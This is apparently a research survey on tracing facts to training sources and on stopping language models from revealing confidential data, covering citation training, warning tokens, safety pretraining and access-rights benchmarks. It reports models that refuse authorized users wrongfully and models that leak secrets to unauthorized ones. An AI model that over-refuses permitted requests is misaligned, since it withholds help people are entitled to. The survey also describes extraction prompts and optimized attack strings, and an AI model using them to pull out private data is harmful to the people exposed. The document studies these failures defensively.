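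Research on the "reversal curse" suggests that a model won't work out the reverse step by itself. Models with this problem learn a fact in one order, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", but can't supply the director's name when a prompt gives the title. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with made-up facts. They trained models on many facts in both orders, to teach them that the relation was reversible, and on the remaining facts in one order only. After ordinary next-token training, the models recalled almost none of the remaining facts in the other order.

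Another training method worked better. It shows the model each fact with some words hidden, followed by the complete fact, so the model has to infer the hidden words from the rest. A model with 4 billion weights trained this way recalled 45% of the reversed facts about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name that came first, the figure fell to 0%, and the same happened on the other two datasets they checked. The model's internal activations for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, as if it had stored them separately.

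*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a matching result under simplifying assumptions: after training in one direction only, a model scores the right answer in the other direction no higher than any wrong one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to word order and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. These experiments reversed facts about people and things, not document tags, but they imply that a model must be trained directly to predict the tag from the text.

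### Scoring the possible sources

A model trained with tags in front of the text can still help to identify a source if other software does the comparing. Keskar and colleagues did this with Bayes' rule:

p(m | x) ∝ p(x | m) p(m)

The software puts each candidate tag m in front of the text x and has the model compute how likely x is. It then multiplies the result by p(m), the prior probability of that source. This requires no further training, but the model must run once for every candidate tag.

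Suppose that a passage has 20 tokens and that each is 0.2 nats likelier under source A than under source B. A nat is a unit of log probability in base e, so each token is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely under A. Log probabilities add up, so the whole passage is 20 × 0.2 = 4 nats likelier, and

p(A | x) / p(B | x) = e⁴ × p(A) / p(B) ≈ 55 × p(A) / p(B)

With equal priors, the odds favor A by about 55 to 1. A difference too small to notice in one word becomes strong evidence over a sentence or two. But if B had supplied 100 times as much training text as A and the priors reflected this, the odds would favor B by almost 2 to 1. Keskar and colleagues found that such priors gave large sources too much weight, so they treated all sources as equally likely.

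Long passages usually contain enough of these small differences for a classifier to identify their source. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a classifier with 160 million weights distinguished six common sources of pretraining text with 98.25% accuracy. Some of these sources, though, such as computer code from GitHub, are easy for people to recognize too.

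A fact that appears in two sources is much harder to trace. If the model learned 555-0142 from both Norland's contact page and the stolen staff list, it will assign those digits a high probability under either tag. The digits then add about 0 nats to the difference in log-probability, and the odds depend on the priors and the surrounding words. "You can reach the depot on 555-0142" reads like a contact page, so it would probably score as one even if the model had memorized the digits from the leak. Paraphrase also makes a fact with only one source harder to trace, because it changes the wording that the score depends on without changing the fact.

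Keskar and colleagues' examples show how sensitive the scores are. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contradictory statements often got the same sources. The score measures how closely a passage resembles each source's text, and the closest source may not be where the model learned what the passage says.

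Later methods that look for the source from outside the model have the same difficulty. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and several variants of each. Some variants paraphrased the article, while others kept its topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. Given a model's answer, the best standard search method had a correct document among its top ten results 37.3% of the time. A scorer trained to reject the variants with missing or changed facts reached 52.2%. Both averages include questions that the researchers had disguised or padded with irrelevant text. The scorer also needs access to the candidate documents, which is a problem if one of them is a stolen file.

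### Training a small model to cite

Khalifa and colleagues trained the model to write the identifier itself, a method they call source-aware training. They first continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on documents that contained identifiers. They then fine-tuned it (a step called instruction tuning) on questions, each paired with an answer and the identifier of the supporting document.

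For this they generated 100,000 short documents, averaging about four sentences. Each combined facts about two to four invented people, such as where they studied or worked. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the people's last names in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Half of the documents supplied the questions for instruction tuning. The test used 20,000 questions about the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen only in pretraining, so it could not repeat citations from the instruction-tuning examples. The software let the model output only identifiers that existed, and the citation score covered only questions the model had answered correctly.

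Khalifa and colleagues compared four versions of the pretraining text. One had no identifiers, and the others had the identifier at the beginning of the document, at the end, or after every sentence. With the identifier at the beginning, the model cited poorly on the test documents, as one would expect from the reversal experiments. It also answered fewer questions correctly, perhaps because it had learned to recall facts only after an identifier.

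Putting the identifier at the end of the document also failed, even though the model then had to predict it from the text. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model learned to predict the identifier from the full document, whereas a question and its answer contain only one fact.

Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. Random guessing among so many documents would almost never succeed. But the repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

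The identifier could stay at the end if the model first answered the question and then wrote out the rest of the document from memory. The model could then predict the identifier from much the same text as in pretraining. This gave reasonable citations and did less harm to ordinary text prediction, though each answer took longer to generate. The method would be risky for confidential documents, because anyone who could read the recitation would learn what the document contained.

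These results also depended on shuffling. The training text included three versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders. More shuffled versions improved citation, whereas copying the facts into other documents improved only the answers. Shuffling may help partly because it changes which fact comes first. When an identifier follows every sentence, the model has to infer it from a fact only after the first sentence, and can then copy it from earlier in the document. If the order never changes, the same fact always comes first, and the model gets little practice inferring the identifier from the others.

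Khalifa and colleagues also had to switch off attention between documents that shared a training sequence. In early experiments with this attention on, the model linked identifiers to facts from neighboring documents, and its citations were much worse.

Because the identifiers contained parts of names, the model might have guessed them from the names in the questions. Khalifa and colleagues checked this by comparing questions about different people with the same last name. The model's ten most likely identifiers for each question overlapped by only 8% on average. When they replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, the model still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. The names helped somewhat, but the model had mostly learned real links between facts and documents.

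### Citing real documents

The invented documents were short and stated every fact in a fixed form. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried source-aware training on about 390 million tokens of more varied text. Their corpus combined Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that the models had not seen. They used titles as identifiers and had a language model rename documents whose titles were missing or duplicated. Titles were much easier to learn than numbers. In a preliminary test, a model with 1 billion weights read a scientific paper and had to pick its identifier. It was right 53.3% of the time with titles and 2.0% with numbers that grouped similar papers.

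The simplest training method, which Huang and colleagues call passive indexing, puts the document's title at the end of each chunk of text. They also tried repeating the title after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done. Their own method, active indexing, adds questions and answers that language models write from the documents. Forward questions ask about the contents of a document identified by its title. Backward questions don't identify any document, and their answers cite a title for each claim. These questions and answers added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus.

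The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct, for the 7-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen2.5. Every model also had the same kind of instruction tuning, which taught it to cite.

| Training before instruction tuning | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
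| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forward questions | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward questions | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Both kinds of question | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

For scientific papers and fictional documents, a citation had to name the document the question was based on. For the other two, any document that supported the claim was enough.

Repeating the identifier had worked on invented biographies but barely helped here. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rigid structure of the earlier data. Backward questions, which train the step from fact to title, helped more than forward ones, as expected from the reversal experiments. Even so, about three quarters of the citations for fictional documents were wrong. The best result on those documents was 36.2%, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

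A further experiment, on the fictional documents alone, helps explain why a title at the end isn't enough. After passive indexing, the model picked the right title 27.0% of the time when given the whole document. More training passes over the same text raised this to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, the extra passes lowered its accuracy from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, it scored 95.2% with the whole document and 54.2% with the question and answer. A model can therefore memorize which title belongs to which document and still be unable to use that knowledge when asked about a single fact. This supports Khalifa and colleagues' explanation for their own failure with identifiers at the end.

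Titles make some citations easy to guess. In a test with trivia questions, a model with 1 billion weights cited the right Wikipedia article 59.6% of the time but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly, probably because the article is often named after something in the question. Active indexing relied less on such guesses. On fictional documents, its precision was 55.9% where the title closely matched the question and answer, and still 40.0% where many other titles matched better. But titles still caused some errors. Asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, the model cited a document about technology in smart cities instead of the one about Boston's infrastructure, which contained the answer. Similarly, if the leaked file had a title such as "Norland staff list", a model could attribute any fact about Norland's staff to the leak, even facts that the company had published.

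A more capable model can still cite less precisely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 52.7% for answer correctness on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 27.6% for the 7-billion-weight model after active indexing, but its citation precision was lower, at 23.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because Huang and colleagues could not restrict it to titles that existed in the corpus.

Few researchers have trained models in this way. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that 72% of approaches to citing from a model's own knowledge used ordinary models, with no change to architecture or training data. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained a model to predict addresses from text, but didn't test whether it could name a source when asked. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes existing models trained with addresses or identifiers as "small proofs of concept" that lack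 modern post-training.

### Does a citation show where the answer came from?

A citation can support an answer without being the source from which the model learned it. In these experiments, the model writes its answer first, then predicts the identifier from the text so far. Khalifa and colleagues could ignore the difference because each of their invented facts appeared in only one original document. On the web, a model may learn a fact from one page and cite another that says the same thing. Huang and colleagues found a mild version of this in their best model for the fictional documents. In 7% of cases, it cited a document that supported its answer but wasn't the one the question came from.

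Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured a related problem in systems that search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt. They replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have answered from memory. Depending on the model, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still cited a passage, although no passage now contained the fact they gave. Software that checks whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. These results show that a citation doesn't prove the model used the source, but the rates don't carry over to a model that cites its training data, because it has no passages in its prompt.

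Naming one true source may also not be enough for a model to decide whether to disclose a fact. A model that recalled only the leaked list would needlessly refuse to give out Norland's depot number, which is also on the public contact page. Khalifa and colleagues left facts with several sources for future work. Huang and colleagues let a model cite several titles for one claim, but their scoring didn't require it to find every document that contained the fact.

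Huang and colleagues also warn that training a model to cite may lead it to reveal more of what it has memorized, including private material. They suggest studying identifiers that hide a source's title, such as hashes (scrambled codes computed from the title). A readable citation of a leaked staff list would reveal that the list exists, even if the model did not output the names.

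## How could a confidentiality tag decide what a model reveals?

A confidentiality tag only labels text, so a developer needs a separate way to turn the label into a decision about what to reveal. The developer could have the model answer every question as if it were writing a public document. The developer could also train the model to produce a warning token inside restricted text, so that software can block what follows. Or the model could recall where a fact came from and then apply a written policy on sharing it. The closest tests of these ideas measured personal data and harmful text in a model's output and did not use confidential documents.

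### Answering every question under a "public" tag

In the simplest design, the developer puts "public" or "confidential" in front of every pretraining document. The developer would tag Norland's contact page "public" and the stolen staff list "confidential". When people use the model, software puts "public" in front of every prompt, which is conditional inference with a fixed tag.

For a question x, the software then samples an answer y from

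p(y | x, public)

A model that had learned this distribution perfectly would answer as public documents do. It would give 555-0142 as the depot's number, because the contact page lists that number. If someone asked it which line Okafor answers, it would do no better than a person who had read only public pages.

Real models may fall well short of this. In training, the loss measures predictions under the "public" tag only on public documents. If none of those documents mentions Okafor, the loss doesn't control what the model predicts when a question about Okafor follows that tag. The number is in the same weights whichever tag comes first, so the model may still recall it. The steering experiments are not encouraging either, since tags in training made only a small difference to which facts a model preferred.

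The operator also has to control the tag. Rallio wanted users to choose tags, and gave a toy example in which different labels made the same model act as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one. With confidentiality tags, though, the software would have to remove any tag a user types, or supply the real one through a separate channel, as Castillo and colleagues did with their labels.

### A warning token between sentences

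The most detailed plan for a warning token, proposed without an experiment, is meant to stop a model from reciting copyrighted passages it has memorized. Courts disagree about when copying by AI models breaks the law, as *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes, but a company may want to prevent recitation anyway.

The developer adds one new warning token to the model's vocabulary and inserts it at the beginning and end of every copyrighted document, between sentences, and at line breaks in code and poetry. If only part of a document is under copyright, only that part gets the token. The developer then pretrains its next base model on the tagged text. It doesn't mask the token during training, because the model has to learn to produce it. A model that memorizes a tagged passage should reproduce the warning tokens along with the words.

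The cheap way to use the token is to ban it. Before choosing each next token, the software sets the warning token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If w is the warning token, the probability of every other token v becomes

p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(w))

Suppose the model has just recited a memorized sentence and gives the warning token a probability of 98%. Banning that token makes each of the others, which shared the remaining 2%, 50 times as likely. Few of them continue the memorized passage, so the model should depart from it. The model might still recite two or three sentences first, and only an experiment could show how often. The ban may also make the writing worse, especially on subjects where most of the good training text is under copyright.

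The more resource-intensive method is to let the model produce a warning token and delete it before the user sees the text. The developer also indexes all the copyrighted training text so that software can quickly search it for exact matches. The software looks up a passage only if a warning token comes before or after it, and stops the output if it finds a long enough match, perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. The proposal estimates that this would save 90% to 99% of the computing needed to check everything. The matches would also show the developer which documents the model had memorized, which could help prevent memorization in the next model.

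The proposal raises a concern about false tags. If much of the training text in some style is under copyright, the model may learn to associate the tag with the style and produce it in original writing. A high probability for the tag therefore doesn't show whether the model is reciting or only imitating. Fine-tuning could make false tags rarer, but it might also teach the model to recite memorized passages without their tags.

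The argument for doing this in pretraining is that copyrighted text is too varied for simpler controls. A method that edits a few parameters, or shifts the model's internal activations in one direction, can't represent every sentence of every protected book. That is a good argument against those methods, but the index also contains every sentence, and it works whether or not the model has learned anything from the tags. Adding the token to an index mainly reduces the resources needed.

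Confidential facts are harder to protect than copyrighted passages because they can be very short. Reciting one sentence from a novel does little harm, so a token at the end of the sentence comes early enough. A line such as "M. Okafor, night dispatch, 555-0142" has already revealed the phone number by the time the token appears. Holding the text back until the software has checked it would solve the timing problem, but the line is much too short to produce a 30-token match.

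### How many of the warnings would be false?

Even an accurate warning token would mostly flag harmless text if confidential text is rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 sentence in 1,000 of a model's output is confidential. The token appears with 95% of the confidential sentences and, by mistake, with 1% of the others. In a million sentences, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
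| Confidential | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not confidential | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged sentences, or about 9%, are confidential, and the rest are false alarms. Even so, 50 of every 1,000 confidential sentences get through.

Catching more of the confidential sentences would hardly change the share of false alarms. If the token caught all of them, 9.1% of the flagged sentences would be confidential, up from 8.7%. Cutting the error rate on harmless sentences from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the flagged sentences confidential.

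Banning the token would disrupt about ten harmless sentences for every confidential one it stopped. If the mistakes were independent, an ordinary ten-sentence answer would have almost a 10% chance of being disrupted at least once. With an index, the software would look up only 1.1% of all sentences, which is a saving at the top of the proposal's range, and it could let the harmless ones through. But it would never look up the 50 confidential sentences that had no token. Scanning a model's output for sensitive data involves a similar trade-off, and Google Cloud lists delays and over-blocking as drawbacks of its own service.

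The share of warnings that are correct and the number of confidential sentences that get through also depend on who is asking. If half of the sentences that a user draws out are confidential, 99% of the warnings are correct. But 1 confidential sentence in 20 still gets through, and because this user is asking for far more of them, more get through in total.

### Recalling the source before answering

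A model could instead decide what to share by consulting a policy. It would first draft an answer that the user can't see, then name every supporting training document it recalls. Software would look up the terms on which each document was shared and apply a rule, such as sharing a statement only if a public document contains all of it. Under that rule, the depot's number would pass because it is on the contact page, but the statement that Okafor answers that line would fail.

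This design keeps the policy outside the weights. If Norland decided to publish its staff list, an administrator could change one entry in a table, whereas the other designs might require retraining. The rule could also depend on who is asking.

Its weak point is recalling the source, since even the best model that Huang and colleagues trained got most of its citations of fictional documents wrong. Under the example rule, failing to recall a public page leads only to a needless refusal, but wrongly citing one for Okafor's line discloses the secret. The software could reduce this risk by checking that the cited page contains the statement. The draft also needs protection, because it contains the answer before anyone has decided whether to share it.

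### Marking sentences that contain personal data

Korbak and colleagues tested a combination of a fixed tag and banned tokens. Their three tasks were avoiding personal data, avoiding offensive text and writing computer code in a standard style. For the personal data task, they trained models on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. An automatic detector assigned the "good" and "bad" tags, marking a sentence "bad" if it found even one phone number, email address, card number, login detail, or name of a person, place or organization. They left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

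The software started each text with the "good" tag and then banned both tags, so the model could not switch to "bad" partway through. Each model wrote 4,096 short texts, and the researchers counted the detected items per character. They also started some models with ordinary pretraining and used tags only for the rest of the training data.

| Part of training with tags | Detected items per 1,000 characters |
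|---|---|
| All of it | 1.3 |
| About the last half | 1.8 |
| About the last tenth | 2.3 |

(The paper gives the last figure for 3.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning, but that is the size of the whole training set. The description of the experiment implies about 0.3 billion.)

The tags did little harm to the model's abilities. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the model with tags averaged 72.5 and a model with standard pretraining averaged 72.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. A model trained without the documents that had the most personal data averaged 71.4. However, the model with tags wrote somewhat less varied text, and in the experiment with computer code, tagging lowered scores on programming problems.

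Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out personal data. In each of ten rounds, it wrote new prompts based on the most successful ones so far. The model with tags throughout took ten rounds to reach the level of personal data that the model with late tags reached after one, but the level kept rising, with no clear sign of stopping. The most successful prompts were lists of email addresses, which the model continued with more personal data even though the "good" tag came first. Although the tag lowered the average amount of personal data, one of these lists produced 58 detected items per 1,000 characters, more than any prompt drew from the model with standard pretraining.

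These results show that a tag can make a model avoid a kind of text. They are weak evidence about whether a tag can stop a model from revealing secrets, because the detector counted an invented phone number the same as a real one, and even counted the name of a city. It would also have labelled the line on Norland's public contact page "bad", because that line contains a phone number. The researchers also didn't ask the models for particular facts from the training data.

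### Steering away from a warning token

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a warning token to make a model with 1.7 billion weights less likely to comply with harmful requests. Automatic classifiers rated the training text for safety. The researchers inserted the token only in passages rated unsafe, at random positions, with enough copies to equal 5% of the passage's length.

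They then changed how the software generates text, using a method they call Safe Beam Search. At each step, it extends several candidate texts by one token and computes how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half where the warning token is most likely and keeps the most probable of the remaining texts.

A well-trained model would give the warning token a probability of about 5% anywhere in an unsafe passage and close to zero elsewhere. The software could detect this difference in the middle of a line, before the model had written the digits of a phone number. For short secrets, this is an advantage over a token that appears only between sentences.

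The researchers tested how often each model complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics. The tag was the last of several measures, and each row from the third onward adds one measure to the row before it.

| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest rating | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
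| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning token and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The token and the search together account for the fall from 20.0% to 8.4%, and the other measures account for the rest. Before the mathematics training, all the models had seemed about equally safe, with success rates near zero. When the researchers introduced the token only in fine-tuning, about 30% of requests succeeded. That model had standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals. The timing of the token may therefore explain only part of the gap.

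On nine general benchmarks, the version with every measure except the token averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.8% for unfiltered text. These scores don't include the effects of the token or the search, but further experiments by the same group suggest slightly more refusals. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the measures at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. With Safe Beam Search, models were safest when the token was present from the start, but they also refused slightly more harmless requests. Their remaining answers were more often helpful. If the model produces the warning token, generation stops, and a developer can show a standard refusal.

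A later start did better in some tests. When Sam and colleagues attacked the models with optimized strings of text, the models that had trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run resisted better. Models with a later start also tended to be safer in ordinary generation without the search.

The safety ratings contained mistakes, and a model can learn from those too. One classifier that Maini and colleagues tried gave an article about motorized sunglasses a high danger score, citing self-harm and radiation, because the article contained a joke about a "massive glowing ball" in the sky. For the final ratings, they used the higher of two other classifiers' scores, which catches more unsafe text but also produces more false alarms.

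Safe Beam Search would need changes before it could protect a secret. It discards half of the candidates even when all are harmless, and it keeps some even when all lead to the secret. A harmful request has many safe answers, but a question about a phone number has only one correct answer, and if the search discards it, the model may write a wrong number that belongs to somebody else. A developer would need to set a threshold above which the model declines to answer.

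Some companies already use broadly similar tags. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the model's safety measures, but doesn't describe the tags. The card's content policies cover subjects such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, but not confidential information.

### Paraphrases, inferences and facts with two sources

Suppose the model tells a caller, "At night you'd get Okafor on the depot line." This discloses the secret in words the staff list never used. A warning token the model memorized as part of the list may not appear with the new wording. The index wouldn't help, because it finds only exact matches. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a stricter filter that blocks any token that would complete a listed sequence, with tests on sequences as short as three tokens. Listing shorter sequences catches more fragments of a protected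 text but also blocks more ordinary phrases, and a thorough paraphrase can avoid every listed sequence.

A "public" tag or a recalled source doesn't depend on exact wording in the same way, but whether either would work on paraphrases depends on how the model generalizes. Korbak et al. and Maini et al. tagged text that a classifier can recognize from its content. But a sentence about who answers a phone looks the same whether or not it is secret, so the model would have to connect the tag to the fact itself.

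Other disclosures don't require a confidential document. Suppose Norland's website lists 555-0142 for night calls, and a local newspaper names Okafor as the only night dispatcher. Anyone who reads both can infer that Okafor answers that number. A model could make the same inference under a "public" tag, with no leaked passage to trigger a warning token. A policy could allow such combinations or block any statement that doesn't appear in full in one public document. The developer has to choose, because a tag on each document doesn't cover what several documents reveal together.

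The leak can also influence what looks like an inference. If public pages leave three possible dispatchers, the staff list in the model's weights may make it favor Okafor. The model could then cite only public sources for its answer, even though those sources don't settle the question. Refusals can also disclose information. If a caller asks about each employee in turn and the model refuses only for Okafor, the refusal confirms the link. To avoid this, the model would have to respond the same way whether or not it knew the answer.

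The depot's number is both public and confidential, since it appears on the contact page and in the staff list. The "public" tag suits this case because the model learns from the contact page to give the number under that tag. A warning token is less dependable. Suppose nothing in the prompt points to either source. If the training text contained three public copies of the number and one leaked copy, the model might predict the token about a quarter of the time. With one public copy and four leaked ones, it might predict the token 80% of the time and often withhold a number that Norland advertises. People copy leaked files from site to site, so the leaked version could easily be the more common one. Removing duplicates from the training text would help only if the developer kept a record of every source in which the fact appeared.

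## How well do models enforce different access rights for different users?

Language models often fail to enforce access rights, even when the prompt states both the rules and the user's identity. In the main benchmark, seven models leaked information on 17% to 75% of the requests they should have refused. Training reduces these failures, and some models have learned to give certain facts only when the prompt contains a secret key. But these experiments put the access rights in the prompt or taught them in fine-tuning, and none attached them to pretraining text.

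Suppose Norland lets Okafor's supervisor find out who answers 555-0142 at night, but not callers. The same question then has four possible outcomes:

| | Model gives the information | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks (authorized) | Correct answer | Wrongful refusal |
| Caller asks (unauthorized) | Leak | Correct refusal |

A test has to count both kinds of error.

### Stating the rules in the prompt

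In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) simulated a company with 45,233 employees. They started from a standard dataset about people's incomes and added random names, salaries, departments and supervisors. For each question, the prompt contained the user's identity, the access rules, and the records of the relevant employee and five others. Users could see all of their own data, but could see another employee's data only if they worked in human resources or supervised that employee. The researchers did no training and supplied the protected facts in the prompt.

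Each model answered 10,500 questions, half of them from users without the necessary rights. It had to reply with only the requested value or a fixed refusal, so software could grade most answers. The first two columns of figures are percentages of authorized requests, and the last two of unauthorized ones. The remaining responses were wrong, badly formatted or impossible to grade automatically.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrongful refusals | Correct refusals | Leaks |
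|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 13.6 | 57.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3 | 19.2 | 34.6 | 16.9 |
| Grok-2 | 95.5 | 3.1 | 65.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 97.5 | 2.0 | 24.1 | 74.7 |
| R1-Qwen (32B) | 94.6 | 1.2 | 34.5 | 55.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.3 | 6.6 | 34.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48.1 | 28.9 | 10.1 | 71.5 |

GPT-4o mini had the lowest leak rate, but mainly because 48% of its responses to unauthorized requests were wrong or badly formatted. Grok-2 refused correctly more often than any other model but still leaked in a third of cases.

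Some models may not have applied the access rules at all. Llama 3.3 handled 97% of salary questions correctly, but only 49% to 57% of questions about each of the other five types of data, such as age and department. A model that always answered would have scored about 50%. People generally regard salaries as private, so Llama 3.3 may have responded to the type of data instead of the user's rights. GPT-4o also had trouble with rights that depend on a relationship, answering correctly only 59% of the time when supervisors asked about their own staff.

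With a simpler rule, models more often made the opposite error of withholding information from authorized users. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) put a secret and a password in the prompt and told the model to reveal the secret only to users who gave the password. Across 500 scenarios, seven commercial models from OpenAI and Google leaked the secret in at most 0.2% of unauthorized requests, but failed to reveal it in 5% to 18% of requests that included the right password. GPT-4o, which had leaked often in the simulated company, leaked nothing here. Matching a password is probably easier than working out who supervises whom, and these prompts also included a worked example. However, these rates cover only final answers, and the reasoning some models wrote beforehand often contained the secret.

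A separate checking step can help with more complicated rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow a policy stating which database tables and columns each role could see. The model had to turn a user's question into a database query or refuse. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o mini refused 76% of forbidden requests when it did everything in one step, and 35% of its refusals were wrongful. When it wrote the query first and a second step checked the query against the policy, it refused 95% of forbidden requests, and about 23% of its refusals were wrongful. The protected data stayed in the database, outside the prompt and the weights, so ordinary database permissions could also have blocked the forbidden queries.

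### Training models to follow the rules

Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, define the ability to enforce access rights through a game. An attacker without access rights knows the public part of an employee's record and questions the model to work out a sensitive part, such as a salary band. If there are G possible values, the attacker's advantage is

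Adv = (P(correct guess) − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than random guessing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. With ten salary bands, an attacker who guesses correctly 28% of the time has an advantage of (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.2. If the attacker can reach that success rate from job titles alone, the advantage will be at least 0.2 even if the model refuses every question.

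Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The researchers use this guarantee to derive an upper limit on the attacker's advantage of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1), which is about 0.46 when ε is 1 and δ is negligible.

This limit can only apply to leakage beyond what public facts reveal, because if ε and δ were zero, the limit would be zero, but job titles would still help the attacker. The limit also applies to records in the training data. In the experiments, the protected facts were in the prompt instead, so the limit guarantees nothing about the models the researchers then trained.

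The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3 on 30,897 correct responses collected with ACCESS DENIED INC, three quarters of which included reasoning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested the models on a newly generated company. The table shows the percentage of responses that were correct.

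| Request | 8B, before | 8B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authorized requests | 96.0 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| Supervisors asking about their staff | 92.4 | 88.7 | 98.8 | 84.5 |
| All unauthorized requests | 14.5 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 50.1 |
| Users falsely claiming to be the employee | 0.9 | 33.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 |

Training nearly quadrupled the smaller model's rate of correct refusals, but part of the gain probably came from learning the required format. Before training, about 12% of its responses didn't fit any of the benchmark's grades, compared with 2% afterwards. Leaks and wrongful refusals together fell from 26.9% of all responses to 16.8%. The new company had the same access rules as the old one, so the test doesn't show whether the model could follow a different policy.

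The training lowered the smaller model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 76.9% to 67.6%, and its score on school mathematics from 89.3% to 86.0%. Without such training, the small commercial model GPT-5 nano refused correctly 50.6% of the time, about as often as the trained 14B model. Neither study by Fazlija's group tested the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

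*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small correction to the model's internal activations for each permission level, without changing the model's weights. The method was tested on records from a simulated healthcare system, again with the protected facts in the prompt. With only written rules, Llama 3.1 leaked in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 42.2%. With the correction, the rates fell to 0.0% and 2.5%. The accuracy of permitted answers hardly changed for Llama and improved greatly for Qwen. The software still has to specify which permission level applies.

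### Unlocking knowledge with a secret key

A company can avoid many leaks from the prompt by leaving out facts the user isn't allowed to see, but it can't do this with facts stored in the model's weights. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to give such facts only when the prompt contains a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens placed in the system prompt, which the operator controls.

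Each training example pairs a question with a preferred response and a rejected one. For a protected question with the key, the preferred response is a detailed answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. For public questions, the model learns to prefer the answer. The loss for a protected question x with key k is

L = − log σ( β log [p_θ(y⁺ | k, x) / p₀(y⁺ | k, x)] − β log [p_θ(y⁻ | k, x) / p₀(y⁻ | k, x)] )

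Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and p₀ is the model before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to p₀. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with p₀.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors to put the facts in the weights. They then protected the facts about 20 of these authors, so the access rights were introduced only in fine-tuning. The middle columns show the overlap with the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect score.

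| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With key | Protected questions answered without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.947 | 0.933 | 69 of 400 (17%) |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.963 | 0.958 | 5 of 400 (1%) |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.983 | 0.976 | 43 of 400 (11%) |

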